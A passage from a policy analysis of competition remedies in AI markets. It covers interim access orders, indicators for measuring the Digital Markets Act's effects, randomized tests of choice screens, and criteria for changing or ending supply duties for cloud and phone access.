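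A slow case can still be useful if the bottleneck lasts. Control over a phone's operating system survives many model releases, so an order that takes effect after 18 months can still correct the problem. But losing access to a particular model harms a company within weeks. Windsurf had less than five days' notice, so no ordinary investigation could have helped it. Disputes over model access need rules that are already in force and an arbitrator who can act within days.

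For cases between these two, an authority can issue an interim order, as the Commission did for WhatsApp. If interoperability doubles the base-case entrant's reach, it turns a loss of $500 million a year into a profit of the same size, so each month of waiting costs the entrant about $83 million. A six-month wait would cost it $500 million, and a 28-month wait would cost it $2.3 billion, which few start-ups would survive.

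The WhatsApp order was quick partly because Meta had previously given rivals access on terms that the Commission could restore. An interim order is much harder to write when the company has never offered access. Google, for example, has to build several of the Android features for outside developers, and rushing work on functions that read the screen and operate other apps would create security risks.

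Interim orders also carry a greater risk of error, because the authority acts before finishing its investigation. Three conditions would limit the damage. The order should expire after a fixed period unless the authority renews it. The recipient should provide a guarantee for the reasonable cost of the service, so that the owner can recover it if the authority later loses the case. The order should cover only things the authority can withdraw, such as accelerator time, hosted access or a connection to an app, and not model weights, because handing them over cannot be undone.

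Authorities can also write orders that still apply when a new model is released, as the Commission did by extending the Android decision to new versions of the listed functions. An order that named a particular version of Gemini would have been obsolete before the features worked.

### What to measure

Authorities know little about what the DMA has achieved. CERRE, the think tank that also published Meyers and Bourreau's work, concludes in *Assessing and Improving DMA Impact* (2026) that neither the gatekeepers' compliance reports nor the Commission's annual reports are a good basis for judging it. CERRE recommends that the Commission require gatekeepers to collect and report suitable data. Feasey and de Streel (2023), in *DMA Output Indicators*, had already argued that success depends on whether users and other companies take up the new options, as well as on whether gatekeepers comply.

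An authority should choose its measures of success before the order takes effect, so that neither side can pick whichever number suits it afterwards. Radic (2026), in *If at First Consumers Don't Switch, Regulate Again*, accuses the DMA's supporters of respecting consumers' choices only when they like the result. Radic contrasts their enthusiasm for Firefox's figures with the fewer than 1% of Meta's users who chose its paid, ad-free subscription. The criticism is fair but incomplete. A low number can mean that people are content, or that the alternative is bad or hard to find, so an authority needs a second measure to tell which.

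The table lists four indicators and the results for each that should change an order. In the last row, tightening means stricter conditions for the companies that receive access.

| Indicator | What to count | Tighten if | Loosen or end if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Customers who change provider or add a second one each year | Few move, and test transfers are still slow or expensive | Transfers are cheap and providers cut prices to keep customers |
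| Use of opened features | Share of requests that rival assistants answer through them | Rivals' requests fail or wait more often than the owner's | Rivals hold a steady share, or nobody uses a feature that works equally well for all |
| New model developers | Firms that train their own models, and the money they raise from investors other than cloud companies | Firms are short of money or accelerators because suppliers refuse or delay them | New firms raise money and can choose among several suppliers |
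| Leaked capability | Thefts, undeleted copies and distillation that investigators trace to recipients | Any confirmed case, or a failed security audit | Open-weight models already match the model that the conditions protect |

The first indicator has a usable baseline, since less than 1% of UK cloud customers change provider each year. For the second, the authority should count small companies separately. PPC Land reports that Blockx concluded Microsoft's Bing would probably benefit before any European search engine if Google's rivals gained ground. That would increase competition, but it would not show that a new firm can enter. The third indicator will move slowly and depends heavily on how investors feel about AI in general, so the authority should compare new developers with start-ups in other parts of the industry.

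Leaks are the hardest problem to detect. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months on cybersecurity tests. If that gap fell to three months soon after an order took effect, the order might be responsible, but so might a new training method or a more generous release by another developer. The authority should check whether the gain is concentrated in models from the companies that received access, and then inspect their training records. During the inspection, it should be able to suspend only the suspected recipient's access, because suspending everyone's would give the dominant company a reason to raise false alarms.

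Randomized tests can show whether a feature or a choice screen works. Suppose an independent auditor picks 200,000 phones at random, and half of them show a new screen that offers rival assistants. If about 10% of people would use a rival anyway, chance would typically make the two groups differ by about 0.13 percentage points, so a real effect of half a point would stand out clearly. Starting remedies at different times also helps to separate their effects. If an authority makes computing cheaper and opens phones to rival assistants in the same month, nobody will be able to tell which remedy brought in a new firm.

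### When to change or end the order

An authority has to check whether access is equal before it draws conclusions from rivals' market share. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) that gatekeepers probably still break the DMA far too often for consumers to benefit fully. If that is right, some of the weak results so far reflect poor compliance and call for stricter enforcement. But if tests show that a rival's assistant gets the same functions at the same speed, and people still don't use it, stricter rules on the same feature will not help. The authority should then look for another bottleneck, such as default settings, and drop the requirement if it finds none.

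Market share should not be the only target. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a permanent Bing default would sharply reduce the leader's share but leave consumers worse off. An order can also succeed without changing shares much if the leader cuts prices or improves its product because customers can now leave.

Ending an order is safe when the dominant company would lose money by resuming its old conduct. In the earlier foreclosure example, cutting off a rival was profitable only if more than 4 million customers, each worth $100 a year, moved to the cloud provider's own assistant. If surveys and past outages show that only 2 million would move, the provider would lose $200 million a year by cutting the rival off, and the supply duty can probably end. If 6 million would move, the duty should stay, even if the provider has complied with it fully.

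The authority can test whether the duty is still needed by lifting it in one country, or for one type of accelerator, for six months. The provider should keep recording prices, waiting times and refusals, and the duty should return automatically if rivals' terms get worse than those of its own division. A provider that expects the test will behave well while it lasts, so the authority should keep checking the records for a year or two after the order ends everywhere. This kind of trial works for price rules, cloud access and phone connections but not for a forced sale, which is one more reason to require stronger evidence before ordering one.
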